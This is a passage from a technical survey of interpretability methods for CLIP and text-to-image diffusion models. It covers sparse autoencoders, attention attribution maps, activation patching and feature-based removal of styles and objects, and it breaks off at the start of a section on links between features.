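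Ablation tests the labels better. The Waterbirds dataset pastes photos of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and CLIP tends to misclassify waterbirds on land. The team ablated the heads whose labels described places and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads in each of five attempts and kept the best result.

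| Model | Unchanged | Random heads ablated | Place heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

The place heads evidently carry much of the misleading information in ViT-L, although random ablation produced 10 of the 25 points of improvement. The gains in the other two models were much smaller. The repair also requires knowing in advance that the background is misleading.

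### Single neurons and sums of words

The neurons in CLIP's feed-forward networks add little to the embedding directly. A follow-up, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), therefore measured what they contribute through later attention layers. In a 12-layer CLIP, only neurons in fairly late layers had a significant effect of this kind, each on fewer than 2% of images. Averaging over all images would hide most of what such a neuron does. Each neuron's effect lies close to one direction, so it can also be compared with text.

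SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, describes the whole embedding instead. It looks for a few words whose vectors, each multiplied by a weight, add up to roughly the image's embedding. A beach photograph might be described as a lot of "sand", some "sea" and a little "dog". The description is easy to read, but the method can only use words from a preset list. A good approximation also doesn't show that CLIP computed the embedding from those concepts.

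### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

Unlike SpLiCE, a sparse autoencoder needs no word list to find its features, but naming them afterwards usually does require one.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 65,536 features of an autoencoder for one of CLIP's late layers. They labeled each feature with the word whose CLIP similarity to a set of images best matched the feature's activity on those images. They scored each feature's interpretability by how close the match was.

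The researchers measured steering with LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder. They showed it a blank white image, set one feature to a high value and asked for a one-word description. A feature scored well if the answer was close in meaning to its label.

| | Steering below average | Steering above average |
|---|---|---|
| Label fit below average | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Label fit above average | 19.9% | 18.8% |

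Only 18.8% of features scored above average on both measures, and Kulkarni and colleagues conclude from this that most features are of little use. But with an above-average cutoff, many features had to fail however good the autoencoder was. The two scores are also only weakly related. Of the features with a well-fitting label, 49% steered well, compared with 41% of the others. A fitting label is therefore poor evidence that a feature will have the effect its label suggests.

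The share of words that became feature labels depended heavily on the word list. On a list of 1,197 visual concepts, 96.3% became the label of at least one feature, compared with 28.0% of the 20,000 most common English words. Some of the missing words probably have no visual meaning, but the autoencoder also missed 27 to 45% of the concepts on two lists made for ImageNet, its training dataset.

To fix this, they keep the 30,000 best features and add new ones for missing concepts. They train each new feature to match the scores that another CLIP model gives its concept. In LLaVA, this raised the average interpretability score from 0.154 to 0.244 and the main steering score from 0.198 to 0.261. Most of that improvement comes from discarding weak features, since the retained ones alone scored 0.238 and 0.263. The new features scored higher than the retained ones on interpretability (0.323) but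 lower on steering (0.231). Their main benefit is that users can ask for a concept the autoencoder had missed.

### Building sparsity into CLIP

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, trained a new CLIP model whose embedding is sparse from the start. They enlarged the embedding 72-fold, to 55,296 numbers, and set negative values to zero. They otherwise kept the usual contrastive training, with 2.2 billion image-text pairs. In the main model, only 0.66% of the numbers are active for a typical input.

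This model classified images about as well as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. Its average accuracy over six standard tests was 75.6%, against 75.1% for the ordinary CLIP. On ImageNet it did slightly worse, at 77.1% against 78.0%. It also found the right photograph for a caption less often, at 43.7% against 45.5%. Qin and colleagues suggest that it concentrates on the main subject of an image, whereas captions often mention several. The larger embedding adds 14% to the size of the image encoder, so the extra parameters may account for some of the accuracy.

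Earlier researchers trained autoencoders on the shared space of an ordinary CLIP model and found that most features responded only to images or only to text. Most features of Sparse CLIP respond to both, so one can name a feature by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and seeing which activate it most. One feature responded to British currency, buildings and food, and the words that activated it were mostly names of cities. Another responded to dog roses and rose hips.

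The team had saved the model at several stages of training, so they could watch features change. One feature responded most to "goatee" at first, later to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham.

They also connected the sparse encoder to a language model and steered its answers. Suppressing the features for an object's name moved the answer away from that object, and boosting the features for another object's name moved the answer towards that one. Strongly boosting many features at once often made the answers abnormally long. These experiments show that the features affect what the language model writes, but they provide little evidence about the CLIP models people already use, whose embeddings are not sparse.

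### Improving CLIP through its features

If sparse features separate the useful information in an embedding from the rest, adjusting them should improve CLIP's answers. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this without labels in *Beyond Interpretability*. Their method, VS2, amplifies every feature active for an image and adds the resulting change to the embedding. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it raised one CLIP model's accuracy from 64.0% to 68.1%. On images of bird species, accuracy rose only from 55.1% to 56.1%.

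The team's own analysis suggests that the features may have little to do with this improvement. They show that, before a final rescaling, VS2 changes an embedding $x$ to

$$x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha\,\epsilon(x)$$

where $b$ is approximately the average embedding, $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering and $\epsilon(x)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. With a perfect autoencoder the last term vanishes. What remains is a push away from the average image, which anyone could compute without an autoencoder.

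Amplifying only selected features could help more. Chatzoudis and colleagues selected features using similar images and their true labels, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 85.4%. But steering with ordinary CLIP vectors and the same labels reached 84.1%, so most of the gain came from the labels.

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to control further training. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it better at ImageNet but often worse on unusual images, such as artistic renditions of objects. Their method, SAE-FT, penalises features that are active for an image but were inactive for it in the original model. It also penalises changes to the embedding that the autoencoder cannot express. The table compares SAE-FT with a simpler penalty on the squared change in the embedding.

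| Fine-tuning | ImageNet accuracy | Average on four shifted test sets | Original features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
| Simple penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

SAE-FT's advantage over the simple penalty is no larger than the variation between its own training runs. The gap was wider on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, where SAE-FT scored 38.1 and the penalty 34.7, but the runs also varied more. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are marginal and consider the main benefit to be that people can follow what fine-tuning changes. In one example, CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner before fine-tuning. Afterward, the "schooner" feature was still active, but the "pirate ship" feature was stronger.

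The 19% for ordinary fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The team writes that fine-tuning erases about 80% of the concepts, but the autoencoder reconstructed the changed embeddings less accurately than a vector of zeros would have. The model may still represent many of those concepts in directions the original autoencoder cannot detect.

### Features that people can recognise

Automatic labels don't show whether people can understand the features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this with 377 participants and six vision transformers. Two were classifiers trained with class labels, and four were foundation models, which learn from broad data for many uses: CLIP, the similar SigLIP, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3.

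The team trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's final features and selected the features that mattered most for classifying 559 ImageNet photographs. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with maps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. They either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described it in their own words. The click score expected by chance is 50. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were.

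| Model | Click score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, small (ViT-S) | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| Classifier, same size as the foundation models (ViT-B) | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models scored below the classifier of the same size. DINOv2 scored lowest on both measures, yet participants were most confident when describing its features, so a feature can seem clear to people who misunderstand it.

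The comparison may favour the classifiers because the images used to train the autoencoders and to select features all came from ImageNet, and a classifier's last features are close to its class labels. CLIP's features for places, written words or artistic styles might have little influence on ImageNet classes and so rarely be included in the test.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlation between segmentation accuracy and how well the descriptions fitted the images was −0.77, which is strong but not statistically significant with so few models. Features active in small, compact areas were much easier to understand, with a correlation of 0.91 between compactness and the click score. This makes sense, because people have little to point at when a feature is spread over half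 the image.

### Whether neurons need untangling

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. A standard example was a neuron in the classifier Inception that responded to both cats and cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread such examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars.

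Cammarata retrained Inception with newer design elements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. He argues that many neurons that appear to mix several ideas respond to offshoots of a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". He acknowledges that the estimate depends on how much one counts as a single job, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

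Some other work on language models supports the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They still found some neurons that combine unrelated concepts.

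inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment but a larger number of them, about 20 times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. An explanation in terms of neurons may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to name. Other critics object to the essay's optimism. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood part of leading models at under 0.01%.

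Some of the CLIP units that Goh and colleagues found responding to unrelated things might count as offshoots on Cammarata's account. But several of the autoencoders described above work on CLIP's embedding, which is a sum of contributions from many components. Individual numbers in the embedding could mix concepts even if every neuron represented only one.

Untangling such mixtures may not require tens of thousands of new features. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) instead rotate the embedding so that a few coordinates are enough to reconstruct each image's vector. They then name each new axis after the closest word. In a user study with embeddings from CoCa, a related image-text model, people preferred the resulting descriptions to those from a sparse autoencoder. However, a rotation has no more axes than the original embedding, so if a model distinguishes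 more properties than that, some cannot have their own axis.

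## Linking prompt words to regions of a generated image, from 2022

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion turn a written prompt into a picture. Attribution maps for these models aim to show which word of the prompt produced each region of the output, whereas maps for classifiers mark regions of the input. From 2022, researchers made such maps from attention weights inside the model. These weights are easy to collect, but it is harder to tell whether they show what a word caused.

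### From noise to a picture in many passes

Most text-to-image models of this period are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, the developer mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $w$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,w$$

As $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls towards 0, so at large $t$ the noisy image is almost pure noise. A network receives the noisy image, $t$ and the caption, and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it.

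The prompt first goes through a text encoder, usually CLIP's or that of a language model called T5. The encoder produces one vector per token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In older models the denoising network is a U-Net, the same kind of network that many researchers use for segmentation. It takes in the prompt through cross-attention, which Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, write as

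$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\Big), \qquad \text{output} = MV$$

$Q$ holds a query vector for each image position, $K$ and $V$ hold a key and a value vector for each token, and $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. Suppose one position has a scaled match of 2 with "dog" and 0 with "grass". The softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the position receives 0.88 times the value vector of "dog" plus 0.12 times that of "grass". The weights for "dog" at every image position form a map for that word.

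Each layer has several attention heads with their own maps, and the network runs again at every denoising step, so an explanation has to state which steps it covers. Hertz and colleagues found that maps from the early steps already show the layout of the picture. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses early maps to predict the quality of the finished image, since a map that stays scattered suggests that the object will come out badly. Later steps mostly refine details. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) also observed in *DifFRACT* that the computation in FLUX.1, a newer model, depends less on the prompt and more on the emerging image as the steps proceed.

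### Adding up a word's attention

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) wanted a single map for each prompt word, linking it to regions of an image generated by Stable Diffusion. They ruled out gradients, which would need a backward pass for every pixel at every step. They also ruled out changing the input slightly and comparing the results, because even minor changes produced very different images.

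Their method, DAAM, collects the word's attention weights from all heads, layers and steps, enlarges each map to the size of the image and adds them up:

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{i,j,\ell} \tilde F^{(i)}_{t_j,k,\ell}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde F$ is the enlarged map for word $k$ in layer $i$, at step $t_j$ and in head $\ell$. Tang and colleagues turned the sum into a mask by keeping the pixels that reached at least 40% of the map's highest value. Unlike Grad-CAM or RISE, DAAM has no target. It sums internal weights without measuring whether the picture would change.

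To test the maps, the team generated 100 images from COCO captions and outlined every visible object that the prompt named. The table gives the average IoU with these outlines, in percent.

| Method | COCO's 80 classes | All nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, trained on outlines of the 80 classes | 84.0 | 32.5 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlines and phrases | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| STEGO, trained without outlines | 35.8 | 53.6 |
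| The whole image as the mask | 20.4 | 21.1 |

DAAM did well for a method that was not trained to segment, though it had access to the prompt and STEGO did not. It scored only slightly lower on 100 further images whose captions had their nouns swapped at random. The test covers only objects that appear in the generated images, so it doesn't evaluate the maps for words whose objects are missing.

Verbs and adjectives have no obvious outline, so people rated the maps for those words instead. They rated maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good" or slightly better, and maps for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings only show that a map is plausible.

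DAAM weights all attention heads equally. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) instead measures which heads respond most to a given kind of concept and favours those.

### Giraffes, zebras and a rusty shovel

Tang and colleagues used the maps to study why some prompts fail. They generated 1,000 images from prompts that named two objects. When the objects were of the same kind, such as a giraffe and a zebra, both appeared in 52% of the images, compared with 61% for unrelated objects. The maps for objects of the same kind also overlapped more, with an average IoU of 46.7% against 22.9%. Both objects appeared in more than 70% of the images with little overlap, but in at most 36% of those with high overlap.

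The team takes this as a sign that the model entangles similar objects. But the overlap may result from the failure rather than cause it. If the model draws only a zebra, "giraffe" has nothing else to match, so its map will probably fall on the zebra too.

The evidence on adjectives is more direct, because the team changed the words. An adjective's map usually extended beyond its noun. For "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the shed, which did not look clean. When the team held the attention maps fixed to preserve the layout and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden", the shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. In this case the broad map matched the area the adjective affected, although the team shows only a few such examples.

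### Maps for words outside the prompt

Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. Image patches and prompt tokens pass through attention together, and the vectors of both change from layer to layer. This makes it hard to map a word that isn't in the prompt to regions of the image, because adding the word to the prompt would change the image.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding tokens that do not affect the image. The user lists concepts, such as "dragon" and "sky", and their tokens pass through the same layers as the prompt tokens, with the same weights. The concept tokens receive information from the image patches and from each other, but the patches and prompt tokens receive none from them.

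The method then compares what attention puts out for each patch, $o_x$, with what it puts out for each concept, $o_c$:

$$\phi = \mathrm{softmax}(o_x o_c^\top)$$

The softmax means that raising one concept's weight for a patch lowers the weights of the others, and the final map averages over several layers. The concept tokens need information from the image, and without it the average IoU on ImageNet photographs fell from 71.0% to 34.9%.

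Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on real photographs, to which they added noise so that Flux would receive the kind of input it was trained on. A medium amount of noise worked best. The scores are again average IoU in percent.

| Method | Model | ImageNet, one main object | PASCAL VOC, one class | PASCAL VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
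| Ordinary cross-attention | Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| Decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The comparison with ordinary cross-attention is the fairest, because both methods explain the same model. DAAM's score depends heavily on the model, and it was only 47.6% on ImageNet with Stable Diffusion 2.

The test with several classes is the most informative about whether a method links words to regions. On the ImageNet photographs, an attention map from DINO, an image model that receives no text, scored 69.4%, so a method can do well there by finding the main object regardless of the word.

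None of these scores measures what caused a generated image. The concept tokens are designed to have no effect on the image, and as with CLIP Surgery, the model may not use the information that the map shows.

### What the text encoder does to the words

DAAM assigns a region to a word by tracking attention to that word's token. But by the time a token reaches the denoising network, the text encoder has mixed in information from other tokens. *Follow the Flow* (2025) tested which tokens carry a concept by keeping some encoded tokens, replacing the rest with padding and generating an image. The encoder splits "pelican" into three tokens, and only "lic" produced a pelican when kept on its own. Attention to "pe" or "an" would then reveal little about where the pelican came from.

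Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, examined how the text encoder builds up a prompt's meaning. They took the vectors from an intermediate layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation and passed them to the unchanged diffusion model to generate an image. They repeated this for every fourth layer to produce a series of images, using both Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a version of CLIP, and Deep Floyd, which uses T5.

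In Deep Floyd, simple prompts took shape earlier in the encoder's 25 layers:

| Prompt | Layers at which correct images emerged |
|---|---|
| One object | 4 to 16 |
| One object with a colour | 16 to 20 |
| Two objects with different colours | 20 to 24 |

Early layers often produced the right objects in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", one layer gave a cake decorated with a cloud and a later one gave clouds as frosting. Only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared by about layer 8, but rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, usually needed the top layers. With T5, a rare animal tended to appear first as a generic animal, then as a mammal and finally as the right species. With CLIP, the first recognisable picture was already close to the final animal.

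The method can also help locate a failure. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", intermediate layers produced a green cat and a blue rocket separately, so the encoder seems to have failed to combine them. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. Among prompts that usually failed, 40% of cases for Deep Floyd and 70% for Stable Diffusion had at least one object that never appeared in the right colour.

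A correct picture from an early layer is good evidence that the layer represents the concept, but a wrong picture is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the diffusion model was trained to use only the encoder's final output. An early layer might represent the dik-dik in a form that the diffusion model can't use.

### Replacing the attention maps

Testing whether attention affects the picture requires changing the attention. Hertz and colleagues did this in Imagen, a diffusion model from Google. They generated an image from one prompt and saved its attention maps $M$. Then they generated a second image from an edited prompt, starting with the same noise but replacing the new attention maps with the saved ones. The value vectors $V$ still came from the edited prompt. This resembles activation patching, except that the purpose was image editing.

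Changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" normally gave a completely different composition, even with the same noise. With the saved maps, the cake kept its shape and position, and the lemons beside it became pumpkins. Saving only the map for "butterfly" preserved the butterfly while its surroundings changed. The maps could also override the prompt. Changing "bicycle" to "car" but using the saved maps at every step still produced a bicycle. Using them only in the early steps let the model draw a car in a similar place.

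Another experiment multiplied the attention to one word by a constant. Lowering the attention to "snowy" produced a mountain with less snow, and raising it produced one with more.

These results show that attention maps influence an image's layout and that the attention to a word influences how strongly its content appears. But they are only examples, without measurements of how often replacing the maps works. Replacing the maps in many layers at once also doesn't show which layers matter. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found large differences between layers in a diffusion transformer. Disturbing the attention in layer 9 gave images unrelated to the prompt, while disturbing it in other layers mostly preserved the content. A map that weights all layers equally could therefore give much of its weight to layers with little influence.

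The experiment also doesn't show that a word affects only the regions its map highlights, or that its effect is proportional to the attention. In the example with "dog" and "grass", the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If their value vectors had lengths 1 and 10, "dog" would contribute 0.88 to the position and "grass" 1.2. Other parts of the network can also spread information between image positions.

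A map can even contain traces of a different word. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) describes a classifier trained to tell from two objects' maps whether one was to the left of the other. It learned to detect traces of the word "left" in the maps instead of comparing positions. *Seg4Diff* also reports that, with an empty prompt, individual padding tokens attended to distinct regions of the image, so even a token with no meaning can have a neat map.

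### Attention compared with the effect of words

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) removed the tokens that received the most attention. In a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 3, the top token in each head received about 9.5% of all attention on average. Across 553 prompts, blocking it left the match between image and prompt practically unchanged, as measured by a CLIP score and a model that answers questions about images.

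The pictures did change. In a smaller test that blocked the same token in all heads, they changed about six times as much as when the team blocked a random token. Wu and Summa conclude that high attention to a token does not reliably show that the image needs that token to match the prompt. That is fair, but it may not apply to words such as "dog", because the team did not determine whether the blocked tokens, nearly all from the text side, were content words, punctuation or padding. Other layers could also have supplied the blocked information.

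In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that mention an object without asking for it, such as "His vest is as green as a cucumber", with prompts that do ask for it, such as "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber". They used the same starting noise for both. Given the first prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large put a cucumber on the man's head.

In the three models whose attention was measured, an object's tokens received 83 to 90% as much attention when the prompt only mentioned the object as when the prompt requested it. Words such as "like" and "no", which signal that the object should stay out of the scene, received less attention than ordinary words. They could still have an effect through the text encoder, by changing the vector for an object word such as "cucumber" before the denoising network receives it.

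The word "cucumber" caused the cucumber to appear. When Huang and colleagues replaced the object's name with a blank, the object appeared in at most 9% of images for any model and type of prompt. The attention maps also highlighted the cucumber, on the man's head with the first prompt and in his hand with the second.

Unwanted objects were more common when their names received more attention. In FLUX.1-dev, the rate rose from 44% of images in the lowest range of attention to 77% in the highest. This fits the idea that attention makes the model draw the object, but the object could also increase the attention, since a patch that already looks like a cucumber should match the word better. To help separate these explanations, researchers could lower the attention to "cucumber", as Hertz and colleagues did with "snowy", and count how many cucumbers disappear.

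## Features and circuits inside diffusion models, from 2023

Attention maps show where the word "cat" matched the picture, but not which parts of a diffusion model use the word to produce a cat. To find those parts, researchers changed the model's internal activity during generation and looked at the resulting images. *GAN Dissection* had done this with a generator's units. In a diffusion model, researchers must also choose which denoising steps to intervene in.

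### Editing directions in the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited images by shifting activations in the bottleneck, the deepest layer of the U-Net. They report that a shift in a given direction has much the same effect on different images and at different denoising steps, and that the effect grows steadily with the size of the shift. Their models generated faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms without a text prompt.

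Each denoising step combines an estimate of the finished picture with a term that points back towards the current noisy image. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that Kwon and colleagues used the changed activity only for the estimate, and only during the steps that settle the high-level content. This requires running the U-Net twice per step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that running it once with a rescaled direction gives very similar edits.

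*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) used the bottleneck of a text-to-image model to guide images towards an artist's style. The bottleneck's activity formed separate clusters for different artists at all four noise levels examined. The bottleneck therefore carries information about style, though many other layers might carry it too.

### Restoring one layer at a time

To compare layers, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied activation patching to Stable Diffusion:

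1. Generate an image from a prompt such as "A bicycle in the style of Van Gogh" and save the activity of every layer.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" and generate again, so that the style disappears.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but copy in one layer's saved activity at every denoising step.
4. Use CLIP to score how well the new image matches the original prompt. A high score means that this layer is enough to bring the style back.

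Many of the U-Net's 70 layers could restore an attribute, and which layers could do so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer, in which image positions exchange information, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Basu and colleagues write that cross-attention layers are not causally important, but one in the middle of the network did restore actions.

In the text encoder, restoring a single place, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the corrupted phrase, recovered all four attributes. This may be partly because the layer comes first. Once it has run, other tokens have taken in corrupted information, which restoring a later layer at one token cannot undo.

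The team then tested the finding by recalculating one weight matrix in that layer so that certain phrases produced the output of a replacement phrase. The edit took less than a second. After an edit to update who is president of the United States, the CLIP score for the outdated name fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit in the other 11 self-attention layers of the text encoder did not work.

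The result did not carry over to all later models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the patching on several of them:

| Model | Text encoder | Single restoring layer in the text encoder? | Restoring layers in the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | One CLIP encoder | Yes | Many |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | Two CLIP encoders | No | About 5% |
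| DeepFloyd | T5 | No | None with a strong effect |

The LocoGen test gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers might receive a prompt that names an artist, while a few receive one that only asks for a painting. If the artist's style disappears, those few layers control the style. In SDXL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control style, and five were enough to control objects. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt, with different layers controlling the British monarch's face and the American president's face.

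LocoGen's test measures something different from the test behind the earlier claim that cross-attention layers are unimportant, so the two results need not conflict, even though they seem to. Suppose a style appears only if two layers both receive the artist's name. Restoring either layer alone, as in the earlier test, would not bring the style back, but changing the prompt for both, as in LocoGen, would remove it. An attribute can therefore look spread out in the earlier test and concentrated in LocoGen's.

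### Training autoencoders on a changing picture

Patching a whole layer shows where an attribute can be controlled, but a layer carries many attributes. Sparse autoencoders split the layer's activity into features. At each denoising step, a layer holds a grid of vectors, one for each position in the image. Researchers treat each vector as a separate training example and ignore its position. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 16 by 16 grid over 50 steps gives 12,800 examples per image. After training, researchers run the encoder at every position to map where each feature is active.

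The same layer processes almost pure noise at the first step and a nearly finished picture at the last, so one set of features may not suit every step. Some teams train the autoencoder on a single step, some mix examples from all steps, and some give it the step number as an extra input.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by training on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in one step. They trained autoencoders on four of its 11 transformer blocks, using images generated from 1.5 million captions. The features still reconstructed activity well when SDXL Turbo took four steps, and even in the ordinary SDXL model, which takes many more.

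After switching individual features on and off, Surkov and colleagues proposed that an early block sets the composition, a later one adds details, and the last of the four fills in colour, texture and style. Features from the bottleneck block had little effect. This does not necessarily contradict the editing directions Kwon and colleagues found there, because their models had no text prompt and Surkov's team changed only what one transformer block adds to the bottleneck.

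For a more systematic test, they generated pairs of images from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as one for a cute pig and one for a cute bunny. They then generated the bunny again while adding features from the pig and subtracting some of the bunny's. A good transfer makes the image match the pig prompt better without changing it more than necessary. For the same amount of change, features gave a better match than neurons in every category of edit except deleting an object, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. Features also beat a simple method that copies the whole difference in activity, although that method worked well too.

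The features selected for these edits partly support the roles proposed for the blocks. Most features for colour, material, background and style came from the last block, and most for objects and details came from the one before it. Few came from the composition block, perhaps because the paired images already had similar compositions. The evidence for that block's role therefore comes from the team's examples.

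### Features in diffusion transformers

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained autoencoders on all 28 layers of PixArt, a diffusion transformer, and gave them the denoising step as an input. The step determines a scale and a shift for each entry of the activity $x$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t$$

On new images, this reduced the average squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102, but the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activity rose only from 0.962 to 0.964. Some features responded to distance or shadow, and others to an eagle or just its beak.

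Activity changed most abruptly at the step when contours appeared. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works from coarse structure to fine detail. They also edited features to remove Rococo ornament from a building and to make a boy look older. These edits are only examples, and the researchers acknowledge that specialised editing methods produce better images.

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the activity of FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion parameters. With ordinary training, over 99% of the autoencoder's features never became active, because a few dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the model's activity. Rescaling the activity so that all dimensions varied equally reduced the share of inactive features to below 30%.

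Steering worked only when the prompt was already close to the feature. A feature for anime style changed the image for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The team suggests that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have produced something related. Steering during the first five of seven steps worked, but steering at every step left visible flaws in the image. Suppressing a feature could remove only small details.

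### Removing a style or an object

Suppressing a feature that represents an artist's style should stop the model from imitating that artist. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used this idea to remove unwanted content from Stable Diffusion 1.5 without changing its weights. They trained one autoencoder for styles and another for objects, each on activations from a different layer, pooled across all 50 denoising steps.

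To find the features for a concept $c$, they compare images with and without it. Let $\mu_i$ be the average activity of feature $i$ at a given step. Its score is

$$\frac{\mu_i(\text{with } c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{with } c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{without } c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{without } c)}$$

A feature that makes up 5% of all feature activity in cartoons and 0.1% in other images scores 0.049 for "cartoon". Most features score close to zero, so the method can select a few with high scores. During generation, whenever the activity $f_i$ of a selected feature exceeds its usual average, the method replaces it:

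$$f_i \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_i(\text{with } c)\, f_i, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

With $\gamma = -1$, an average of 1.5 and a current activity of 2, the new value is −3. This goes further than ordinary ablation and pushes the image away from the concept.

Cywiński and Deja tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects that measures whether the target concept disappears and whether other content survives. They report better results than earlier methods for styles and objects, without harming the model's overall performance. They also report that one autoencoder can remove several concepts at once, and that the method resists prompts designed to bring the removed content back.

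These results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. The autoencoders' training prompts covered the same 50 styles and 20 objects as the benchmark, although the wording differed. An autoencoder for general use would have to represent far more concepts. The benchmark also cannot detect damage to anything outside its list.

*SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that training without labels may spread one concept over several features, so that removing it takes more computation. It therefore uses labels during training to tie concepts more closely to features.

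### Tracing links between features

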